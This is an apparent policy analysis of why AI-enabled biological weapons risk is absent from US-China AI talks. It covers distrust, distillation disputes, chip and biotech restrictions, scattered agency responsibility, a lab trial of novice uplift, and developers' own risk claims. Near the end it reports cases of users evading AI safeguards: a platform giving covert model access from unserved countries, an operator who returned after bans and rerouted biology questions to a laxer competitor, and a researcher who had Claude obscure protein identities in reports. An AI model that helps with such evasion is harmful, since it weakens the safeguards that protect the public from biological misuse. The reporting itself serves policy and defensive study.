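Some of the distrust concerns the talks themselves. War on the Rocks lists governments' reluctance to disclose what their systems can do among the main obstacles to AI arms control. That reluctance would soon hinder a discussion of how to test AI models for biological risks. American specialists who explained which tasks they now consider too easy to be worth testing would reveal how capable the best American models are. Explaining how their safeguards work might also reveal where the safeguards fail.

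The dispute over distillation makes American companies even more cautious. Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, which can cost far less than building the same abilities from scratch. Before the May summit, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In July, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI impressed Silicon Valley with its open-weight model Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Beijing has called the accusations groundless and promised to retaliate if Washington acts on them.

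AI companies look for accounts with unusual patterns of questions to catch customers who are copying a model, and they use some of the same monitoring to catch customers who want help with a pathogen. An American engineer who explained to Chinese colleagues how a company detects biological misuse might therefore also show them how to copy its model without getting caught.

Washington can also learn from such talks, as the former officials Chow quotes would point out. But that will not reassure an official who thinks the United States is ahead, because the side with more secrets to protect usually loses more in an even exchange.

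American companies have already had to decide how much to reveal. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, and Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS* lists the review. SecureBio's reviewers read the unredacted text and then published their conclusions, so Anthropic had separated what anyone may read from what only a trusted reader may see. Government specialists from both countries could start with such public material and ask each other how they reached their judgments, without revealing detection methods.

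### The sceptics in Beijing

Chinese critics believe that the United States wants safety rules because it is losing its lead. The state newspaper Global Times said in a July commentary that Washington no longer expected to knock China out of the AI race and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible (quoted in Asia Times, 2026). The same article quotes Chen Xia, a columnist from Shandong province, who expected the September summit to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology. He thought the United States wanted global rules that would leave other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

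Chen does not speak for the government, but officials have made similar complaints. Xiao reports that after Bessent floated sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The foreign ministry dismissed American calls for slower development as "fear-mongering".

One reason for that reaction is that the best-known of those calls also contained a plan for staying ahead of China. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers slow down when models become too dangerous for existing safeguards. In the same essay he urged the United States to block chip sales to China, restrict distillation and prevent the theft of model weights. Zhao thinks Beijing will naturally weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits. He also notes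 that the foreign ministry objected to Amodei's framing of the issue and took no position on any particular method of slowing down.

Chinese writers mention chips more often than any other grievance. The United States has banned exports of the most advanced Nvidia processors to China since October 2022. In 2026 it began to allow some sales on strict terms. Around the time of the May summit, according to the Fudan scholars, the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. The H200 is a second-tier Nvidia chip. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, which made the Chinese worry about tampering. Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips by late May.

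American and Chinese officials explain the lack of sales differently. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips. The Fudan scholars say this explanation leaves out the American conditions. Both could be right, because a government that fears losing its supply has good reason to develop its own, and even more if the chips on offer come with foreign inspections. The scholars call the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue.

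Chinese developers also lack normal access to the best American models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A Chinese official could therefore take an American offer to discuss the dangers of those models as a lecture. Distrust now also affects whether each side uses the other's models. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database announced a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. American officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models.

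The critics in Beijing are right that the United States wants to win the race. But a government can also want to keep terrorists from getting biological weapons, and it would still want this if it stopped trying to win. The Fudan scholars seem to accept this, since they interpret Bessent's focus on non-state actors as a move away from military rivalry and towards a threat that both countries could acknowledge.

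American negotiators have tried to keep AI and export controls separate. After the New York talks, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Kimmel also recommends keeping export controls in the economic talks. Many in Beijing may see this separation as the problem itself, because it would let the Americans discuss their fears about AI while preventing the Chinese from discussing export controls in the same talks. It may also be hard to maintain because Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng deal with both trade and AI.

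Xiao's criticism is more useful because she also criticises her own government. She says that Washington asks for help with shared risks while expanding sanctions, but also that Beijing has called for serious technical discussions without publicly setting out an agenda or specific goals, leaving the Americans to suggest most of the topics. She considers biological misuse, along with cyber risks, a logical place to start. If Beijing proposed it, American sceptics would find it harder to say that China only wanted to stall, and Chinese sceptics could no longer call it an American idea.

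### China's preference for larger forums

China wants many countries to set the rules for AI together, with the United Nations at the centre. Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries.

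China holds this position partly on principle and partly out of self-interest. Developing countries have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly, and many of them care more about getting AI than about limiting it. China can offer them cheap open-weight models. Asia Times counts 28 countries, mostly developing ones, that formed AI partnerships with China at the Shanghai conference. China is likely to find more support in a forum where these countries have a say than in one where it faces the United States alone.

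Beijing is also working outside the UN. It has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and the Framework's section on international cooperation names that body, not the UN, as a platform to use. Some people in Washington see the organisation as China's reply to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Trump rejects any "globalist regulation". The two governments therefore disagree about where to discuss AI, even before they choose topics.

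China's preference for multilateral forums gives it a respectable reason to avoid bilateral talks on biology. Its diplomats can say that the Biological Weapons Convention already exists and nearly every country belongs to it, and that poorer countries should not have to accept rules about biological research that two great powers wrote without them.

That objection is reasonable if the two powers want to make rules for everyone, but it applies less to an exchange of experience, which binds nobody. The United States and China also build most of the leading models, so they could act while a larger group was still debating its agenda. They could later take any agreement to the UN, as Zheng Lefeng suggested in the Brookings collection. Starting with bilateral talks would also suit Xi, who, Liu observes, welcomes being treated as Washington's principal counterpart.

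### Biotechnology becomes a contest of its own

US distrust of China extends to biotechnology as well as chips. In December 2025, Trump signed the annual US defence law, which contained two measures aimed largely at Chinese technology. One of them, the BIOSECURE Act, stops federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern". The White House budget office must publish the first list of these companies by 18 December 2026.

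A company involved in biotechnology can get onto that list in two ways, according to The National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026). The budget office can list it if the Pentagon has already named it as a Chinese military company. The office can also list it without the Pentagon if the office finds that the company acts for a hostile government and poses a security risk. The Pentagon's list includes two Chinese genetics companies, BGI and MGI.

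The case of WuXi AppTec shows why Chinese officials doubt the security argument. The company does research and manufacturing for many American drug makers. In June 2026 the Pentagon added it to the military list, saying in a one-sentence explanation that it had indirect links to the Chinese state and armed forces. WuXi sued, and in August a federal court blocked the listing, but customers had already cancelled contracts. The government had relied on a claim that a state aviation fund owned 5.32% of WuXi. The court found that 5.32% was the share of the fund's own money invested in WuXi, and that the fund owned closer to 0.001% of the company.

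A Chinese critic can cite the ruling to say that American officials blacklisted a company on evidence they had misread, and an American can reply that a Chinese company sued the Pentagon in an American court and won. The win may not last, because the Pentagon removed WuXi but kept the right to list it again, as The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) explains. The budget office could also still put WuXi on the new list by the other route.

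The second measure, the COINS Act, concerns American investment in China. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules under the act that would prohibit many investments in Chinese biotechnology, including vaccines, gene therapies and tools for biological design. The public can comment until 7 December. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the proposal in the committee's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026). He complained that American money was helping China's industry while American laboratories with "higher ethical standards than China" stood empty.

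American investment law had singled out biological AI before this. The Legal 500's *Outbound And Down* (2026) notes that rules in force since January 2025 bar Americans from investing in a Chinese AI system trained mainly on biological sequence data if its training took more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. The limit for general AI systems is ten times higher. Bessent's Treasury therefore treats biological design tools as especially sensitive technology, and these are the same tools whose dangers he might discuss with China.

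China has imposed restrictions too. A week before the Treasury's announcement, it limited transfers of ownership for certain biotechnologies, including cell and gene therapies, according to BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals*. The state newspaper China Daily then ran a column headlined *Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech*. Other American proposals would go further. A pending bill would let officials screen licensing deals with Chinese companies, and a House committee report urges limits on the use of clinical data from China. The National Law Review's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy* (2026) describes these measures as part of a single effort to speed up American biotechnology while keeping money, data and know-how from China.

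Washington has also cut research ties on safety grounds. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern". Such research alters pathogens in ways that may make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In July 2026 the administration replaced the earlier federal oversight rules with a single policy based on an experiment's possible consequences rather than a fixed list of pathogens. Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the new policy does not mention China, so it gives no sign that Washington has relaxed the 2025 limits.

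The funding order probably does little harm to Chinese science, which gets most of its money from within China. It may matter more as a signal that Washington considers Chinese laboratories unsafe. It also reduces contact between the researchers best placed to discuss safety standards.

All this has changed what "biosecurity" means in Washington. In the name of the BIOSECURE Act, the word refers to keeping Chinese companies out of American supply chains. A Chinese official invited to discuss biosecurity may reasonably wonder which meaning the Americans intend, especially when the invitation comes from the Treasury.

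The two countries still have a common interest despite their commercial contest. Neither the Treasury's proposal nor the Chinese rules restrict licensing deals, which suggests that each government still sees some benefit in working with the other's industry. American companies are also wary of a complete break. "We cannot restrict our way to success," said John Crowley, who heads the American industry's main trade association. Rules about who may own a gene therapy company also have no bearing on whether a chatbot should help a terrorist. Negotiators could make that clear by writing "biological weapons" or "misuse by non-state actors" instead of "biosecurity".

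The timing will make this harder, because the first BIOSECURE list is due within days of the presidents' December meeting in Miami.

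## Institutions and timing as the obstacle

Biology may also be missing from the official AI talks because raising it is nobody's job. Asia Society makes this argument about AI safety in general. It accepts that mistrust matters but thinks bureaucracy may be the more immediate constraint, because both governments have what it calls an "expertise-authority gap". The officials who can tell companies and ministries what to do are not the ones who know how to test an advanced model. Talks on biology would also need people who understand pathogens, and most of them work in health and agriculture departments that have little to do with AI or China policy.

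### Scattered responsibility in Washington

The US government's largest group of experts on testing advanced models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI examine their models, but it can't stop a release. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that CAISI would be allowed to share information with them.

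An executive order of June 2026 set up a second testing system, mainly for hacking. This system is also voluntary, and it encourages companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Security agencies use a secret test of cyber abilities to decide which models to cover, so the system would apparently not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at virology. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the order and wants to lead on advanced models generally. The National Security Agency, which is much more powerful, will also insist on a major role.

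The Department of Energy comes closest to having what talks on biology would need. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The agency and the company also built a filter that recognises dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other developers. Asia Society thinks this expertise would be hard to leave out if the talks turned to weapons of mass destruction, and that these weapons might even be the easiest subject to start with.

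This experience is with nuclear weapons, though, and the US government has never organised its work on biology the same way. The Energy Department and its predecessors have built nuclear weapons and guarded their secrets since the 1940s, so its staff know which questions are dangerous. Knowledge about pathogens is much more widely spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture regulate laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, the National Institutes of Health funds research, the Pentagon runs biodefence programmes, and the State Department deals with the Biological Weapons Convention. Each could send a useful person to the talks, but none is an obvious choice to lead a discussion about AI.

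### Scattered responsibility in Beijing

The Chinese government has a similar problem, which Matt Sheehan describes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* as a tension between access and power. He writes that the people best placed to deal with Americans often have little power at home, and that powerful people often have little experience of foreigners or interest in talking to them. He admits that turf wars in Beijing are hard to understand from outside and that some of his account is informed speculation.

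Sheehan suggests different counterparts for different subjects. For model testing, he recommends the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and has written most of the country's binding AI rules. It already requires companies to register and test models, though for most of the past five years its main concern was political content. For AI policy as a whole, he prefers the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which has quietly coordinated AI policy between ministries since 2023. He suggests the science ministry for discussing where the technology is going and the industry ministry for discussing its practical uses. He does not suggest a counterpart for biology.

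China also did not send a health official to Geneva in 2024, as far as the public list shows. Sheehan lists Chinese participants from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission. He believes the Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. If so, none of the nine bodies represented was responsible for public health.

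China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, set up a mechanism for coordinating health, agriculture, science, foreign affairs and military officials, overseen by the Party's top national security body. On paper, oversight of biosecurity and AI overlaps near the top, because Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has positions in both that body and the commission above the Cyberspace Administration of China. But Cai does not normally negotiate with American officials, and lower down the two systems seem to have much less contact. Asia Society observes that Chinese institutes able to test AI models do not appear to have ties with biosecurity experts comparable to those of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

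The closest thing China has to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, although some of its members do. An American agency looking for an equivalent would have to choose among those members, one of which, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist.

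A dialogue on AI-enabled biological risk would have to fill at least five roles on each side:

| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the talks | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng, with the NDRC or the foreign ministry as possible delegation leads |
| Test AI models | CAISI | Bodies under the CAC; members of the AI safety association |
| Judge which biological knowledge is dangerous | Health and agriculture departments; biodefence laboratories | Health and agriculture authorities; military medical institutes |
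| Deal with the Biological Weapons Convention | State Department | Foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control |
| Make AI companies comply | No clear owner | CAC, for public AI services |

### Biology in an economic channel

Trade negotiators lead the 2026 dialogue on both sides. Sheehan considers He Lifeng the logical counterpart for Bessent, and the two already meet on economic matters. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade with the United States and used to run the NDRC. Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, reportedly helped set up the AI dialogue before the May summit, although his ministry has little to do with AI policy.

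This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He meet often, and both can reach their presidents more easily than the diplomats in Geneva could. The economic side of the relationship also produces results. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and a working group on agriculture is due to follow, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But trade negotiators had a clear task, to choose $30 billion of goods on each side for lower tariffs, and the AI negotiators have not been given one as definite.

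AI has moved more slowly through the same channel. AI Safety in China reported that Bessent said in May the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They began about eighteen weeks later, in New York. In July, Quartz cited one person with knowledge of the plans who expected China to spend the next month deciding which ministries would send officials. The delay fits the view that Beijing had no obvious team to send, though governments often take that long to prepare talks.

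Bessent named biological weapons in September, so an economic official can mention the subject, but pursuing it is harder. Asia Society expects that coordinating the other departments will be enough to stretch Bessent's small staff. To pursue the subject, someone on that staff would have to find biologists elsewhere in the government, agree with several agencies on what they could tell China, and then ask He Lifeng's office to do the same.

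Health and science officials could join through a working group under the main dialogue. Sheehan imagines the CAC leading such a group on testing. A similar group on biology could bring together model testers and public health specialists. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask the public for comments on AI, as it did when designing the Board of Trade. A virologist or a company that tests models could then point out a gap that no department had noticed.

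Arms-control officials are the most obvious but also the most awkward candidates. China's foreign ministry has put its Department of Arms Control in charge of coordinating AI matters, and the department's head is titled coordinator for AI affairs. The department also handles the Biological Weapons Convention. If the foreign ministry leads the Chinese delegation, Sheehan expects it to work through this department, which he would consider an improvement on 2024. In the US, the under secretary for arms control is responsible for both the convention and Trump's AI verification project. These two offices could probably start work sooner than any others.

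They have also been accusing each other over biological weapons, so they would bring that quarrel to the AI talks along with their expertise. Leaving them out would avoid the quarrel, but the Treasury would be discussing biological weapons without the people who know the treaty.

Unofficial talks show the same split. The Chinese partner in the biosecurity dialogue that NTI convened is an arms-control association, while economic officials run the official AI dialogue. A recommendation on synthesis screening may be well known in one part of the Chinese system and little known in the other.

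### The loss of health and science contacts

American and Chinese health officials used to have many more chances to talk about disease. The US CDC opened an office in China in 2003, and its staff knew whom to call when something unusual happened. The office supported the response to human infections with H7N9 bird flu and helped develop China's influenza surveillance, according to the CDC's *China factsheet*.

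The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had lost most of its staff in China before COVID-19 appeared. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* reported that its office there had about 47 employees in January 2017 and about 14 by early 2020. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) found that Joe Biden's claim that only four were left was too low, but that the number of American staff assigned to threats like the new coronavirus had fallen to zero. PoliticusUSA's *The United States Slashed the CDC’s Staff in China Before Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), citing Reuters, added that the National Science Foundation and the US Agency for International Development had also closed their Beijing operations.

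One particularly useful post that was lost belonged to Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency and advised a programme that trains outbreak investigators. She left in July 2019 after learning that Washington would end the post that September, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China’s Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*. Had she stayed, she could have asked Chinese colleagues about the new virus, though nobody can know whether she would have heard about it earlier than Washington did, since local officials in Wuhan were also hiding information from Beijing.

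The channel between the two countries' disease-control agencies is smaller but still exists. On 7 May 2026, less than a week before Trump arrived in Beijing, the head of China's agency met the acting director of the US CDC's China programme, who was about to leave her post. China CDC's *Director Wang Jianwei Meets with Dr. Jeanette Rainey* (2026) reports that he thanked her for advancing cooperation and gave her a certificate. The two agencies also still work together on training, and the CDC describes a workshop in Beijing for more than 100 mentors of Chinese epidemiologists. None of this concerned AI, but it shows that health officials can keep meeting while their governments argue about Wuhan.

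Other contacts are disappearing. The United States formally left the World Health Organization in January 2026 (*From charity to connectivity*, Asia Times), so its officials no longer sit with China's as fellow members. In June, Mandavilli (2026) reported in *New Plan Scales Back C.D.C.’s Work on Diseases Abroad* that Washington would reduce the CDC's work in other countries. John Blandford, a specialist quoted in the article, fears that the government will treat the CDC as a contractor and undervalue relationships that become crucial in emergencies.

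Joint research has suffered too. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, and it supported decades of joint work by the two countries' agencies. In the best-known health project from that period, the US CDC and Chinese scientists followed nearly 250,000 women and showed that folic acid prevents serious birth defects. The governments renewed the agreement about every five years until 2023, when the US would agree only to short extensions. It lapsed in August 2024. That December, officials signed a new version, backdated to August, which nominally lasts until August 2029.

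The new version of the agreement is much narrower. It covers basic research between government agencies, and the State Department said it would not help to develop "critical and emerging technologies". The US list of those technologies includes AI and biotechnology, so the agreement gives little official basis for joint work that combines them. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health also barred researchers in China from its restricted databases of human genetic and health information. Washington had security reasons for these decisions, but they leave fewer American officials who know a Chinese biologist well enough to suggest a private conversation about AI.

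### Nuclear weapons, hacking and pathogens compared

Timing is the other half of this explanation. Before the Geneva talks in 2024, Heslop and Keep had already recommended biology as a topic, but nuclear weapons and then hacking got onto the leaders' agenda ahead of biology.

| | Nuclear control | AI-driven cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent visible incident | None involving AI | Claude Mythos in April 2026; the Hugging Face breach in July | COVID-19, but its origin is disputed and AI had no known part in it |
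| Existing doctrine | Long-standing rules on who may order a launch | Weak; each side accused the other of hacking despite the 2015 accord | A treaty banning the weapons, without inspections |
| Responsible agency | Clear in both capitals | Several, competing for control | Scattered, with nobody responsible for AI |
| Simple sentence for leaders | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons (agreed in 2024) | The two sides warn each other of serious incidents (agreed in 2026) | AI should not help anyone make a biological weapon (no public agreement) |

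Events gave hacking the most obvious push. Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group in April 2026. Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or an excuse to restrict China's access, Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. China therefore had its own reason to talk about hacking. Bessent also mentioned the jump in ability that Mythos represented just before he announced the talks on CNBC, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

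The Hugging Face breach in July gave officials a second example, this time with no hostile government behind it. The United States proposed its system of incident alerts two months later. Both governments had shown interest in an emergency channel before the breach, so it can't have been the only reason for the proposal, but it probably made the idea easier to explain.

Biology has had no comparable public event. Kimmel mentions violent extremists who have used AI to plan attacks, but no biological case. Trump seems to see the subject mainly as good news. When Fox News asked him in May whether China might accept guardrails, he said it was hard to add them while competing, then praised the cures that AI was bringing. An official who wants him to think about pathogens has to describe something that has not happened, using test results that specialists dispute.

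Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear decisions without an AI accident to prompt them, so an incident is not essential. Both governments already had rules about who could order a launch, and American policy had required a human "in the loop" since at least 2022. The presidents only had to state publicly what their armed forces were already supposed to do. The two countries could do much the same for biology, since both have belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention for more than forty years.

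A subject doesn't need a single responsible agency to reach the diplomatic agenda. Many American offices compete to lead cyber policy, and hacking still reached the top of the agenda, perhaps partly because so many people were pushing it. Biology has plenty of experts, but no office has much to gain from taking charge of it, which seems a more serious handicap than unclear lines of responsibility.

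The institutional explanation is least able to account for the lack of an agreed sentence on biology. Presidents need a capable agency if they want their engineers to compare tests every few months, but they hardly need one to say that AI should not help terrorists make biological weapons. The two presidents agreed on a line about military AI in Shenzhen without even publishing a text. Perhaps nobody drafted a sentence on biology, or one government objected to it.

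### If one agency were in charge

Suppose Trump put one American agency in charge of AI and biosecurity and gave it biologists, model testers and the authority to speak for the government. If bureaucracy is the main obstacle, Beijing would probably name a counterpart within a few months. Official summaries of US-China meetings would then mention biology, and the two teams could begin comparing tests even if relations had not improved.

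Because of suspicion over biological weapons, Beijing's response would depend on which US agency was chosen for the talks. Beijing might accept a public health agency but refuse one connected with the Pentagon or with the State Department's complaints about treaty violations. Even with a health agency, the talks might stop if someone mentioned an outbreak or a military laboratory.

The two sides would probably still meet despite a general distrust of each other's motives. Each would share only what it had already published, the Chinese would ask about chips, and new export controls or a crisis over Taiwan could end the exchange. Talks on hacking would have the same problems, because this kind of distrust has little to do with pathogens.

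Past experience supports parts of all three predictions. American and Chinese arms-control officials had clear responsibility for biological weapons when China stopped attending their meetings, so having the right agency is not enough. The two countries' disease-control agencies have kept in touch through the same years, which suggests that the choice of agency matters a great deal. The two governments discussed hacking first, even though it causes some of their worst grievances and Asia Society calls it particularly sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure.

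Hacking's place on the agenda is strong evidence that institutions and timing matter. If the level of distrust decided the agenda, hacking should have been near the bottom. Visible incidents and interested agencies explain its place much better, though they explain less about what would happen once the two countries began discussing biology.

Washington could fairly easily test whether government organisation is the obstacle by adding a public health official to its delegation for the next round and asking Beijing to do the same. If China sent someone from its disease-control agency, the two officials could start with how each country checks AI models for biological misuse. If China kept refusing even after the United States offered to leave laboratories and COVID-19 out of the discussion, it would be hard to keep blaming how the two governments are organised.

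## How much AI adds to biological risk, and whose models matter

Governments sometimes overcome suspicion and bureaucracy when a danger is obvious enough, as they did with hacking in 2026. The biological danger from AI is less obvious. In the best experiment so far, AI models from 2025 gave amateurs little help in a laboratory. The companies that build the newest models now say they can't rule out that these models could seriously help experts. Much of this evidence comes from American companies that Beijing distrusts, and many of the safeguards they describe don't work on a model that anyone can download.

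### The laboratory trial

Until 2026 most public evidence about uplift came from written tests. AI models had beaten experts on questions about laboratory methods, but it was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the lab work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 volunteers in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

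Most of the volunteers were undergraduates. Half were from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together imitate how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught the volunteers the techniques or told them which supplies to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

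Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. If 10 in 100 beginners could complete a task with the internet, about 14 could complete it with AI. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

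The volunteers with AI did tend to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more volunteers reached the step with AI than without it. Among those with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Some might have finished the harder tasks with more time.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that required them to analyse genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Volunteers who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it little.

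A real attacker would have a harder job than the volunteers did. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. They also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. But the volunteers had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed a model a picture of their work, so a more practised user might have got more help from the models.

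The trial's biggest limitation is that it tested only models released in August 2025 or earlier. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer systems built for biology make fewer of the errors that held their volunteers back. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, so an official who cites this one to dismiss the danger is relying on results from models that are more than a year old.

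Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, ran the trial. Its funders included Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. AI companies would presumably welcome evidence that their products add little danger, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which left them little room to adjust the result.

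### What the developers say about their own models

The large AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. The Cambridge volunteers mostly used earlier models, so their results don't show whether the rating was right.

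Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a separate chapter on known chemical and biological weapons. The company's threshold for these weapons is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain one and use it to catastrophic effect. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed that threshold and could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic added safeguards and described the remaining catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible".

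In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not reached its separate threshold for new kinds of weapon.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026), Anthropic said tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, it said, "the evidence is no longer certain", so it made Fable 5 refuse a wide range of dual-use questions.

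The companies say they cannot rule out the danger, but they have not shown that it exists. Their warnings are still somewhat credible, because a company that blocks biology questions turns away paying scientists. But warning about a model also advertises its power, and Anthropic's chief executive uses such dangers to argue for keeping chips from China. Outsiders cannot easily check the claims, since the test questions may themselves be dangerous. Chinese officials, who at first suspected that the warnings about Mythos were hype, would have to accept much of what the companies say without proof.

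Developers who worried about misuse by novices now also worry about misuse by experts. This concern is harder to fit into talks about non-state actors, because the "well-resourced threat actors" most likely to have laboratories and trained staff are governments.

AI agents may blur that distinction again. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how a general-purpose model could help someone choose a specialised biological tool, operate it and understand its output, without making any scientific discovery itself. The Forum presents this as a possibility, and the Cambridge trial suggests that help from a model may not lead to success in a laboratory.

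### Misuse cases without named countries

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of possible biological weapons work on its platform. As far as it knew, no company had publicly shared evidence of such work on its own platform before.

In May, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape immunity. They seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later rerouted sensitive biology questions to a more permissive competitor.

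This is the "safety arbitrage" that Kyle Chan of Brookings warned about, although the users were scientists, not terrorists. Anthropic does not name the competitor or its country.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this person to its weakest models, and the company thinks those models gave limited, mainly clerical help. In a case involving viruses related to smallpox, the newer Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the project focused on weakening the virus.

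The remaining two cases concerned toxins that might also lead to medicines. In one of them, a researcher in a national programme told Claude to keep the identities of certain proteins vague in progress reports. The filters are designed mainly to catch help that would make known, catastrophic weapons accessible to novices, so they let most of the toxin work through.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, or that its models are about to cause a biological attack. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The newspaper's own phrase, "potential plots", is stronger than Anthropic's evidence supports. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* applied the company's remark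 about "evidence of capability" to the five cases, but Anthropic was describing controlled tests of its models.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. This suggests that the five cases are not isolated, but also that scientists at these institutions are usually doing nothing alarming.

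The company withheld the countries and institutions in its biological cases because naming the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. It did name countries for conventional weapons, placing three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes the whole publication as covering cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and a hurried reader could easily apply that list to the biological cases as well.

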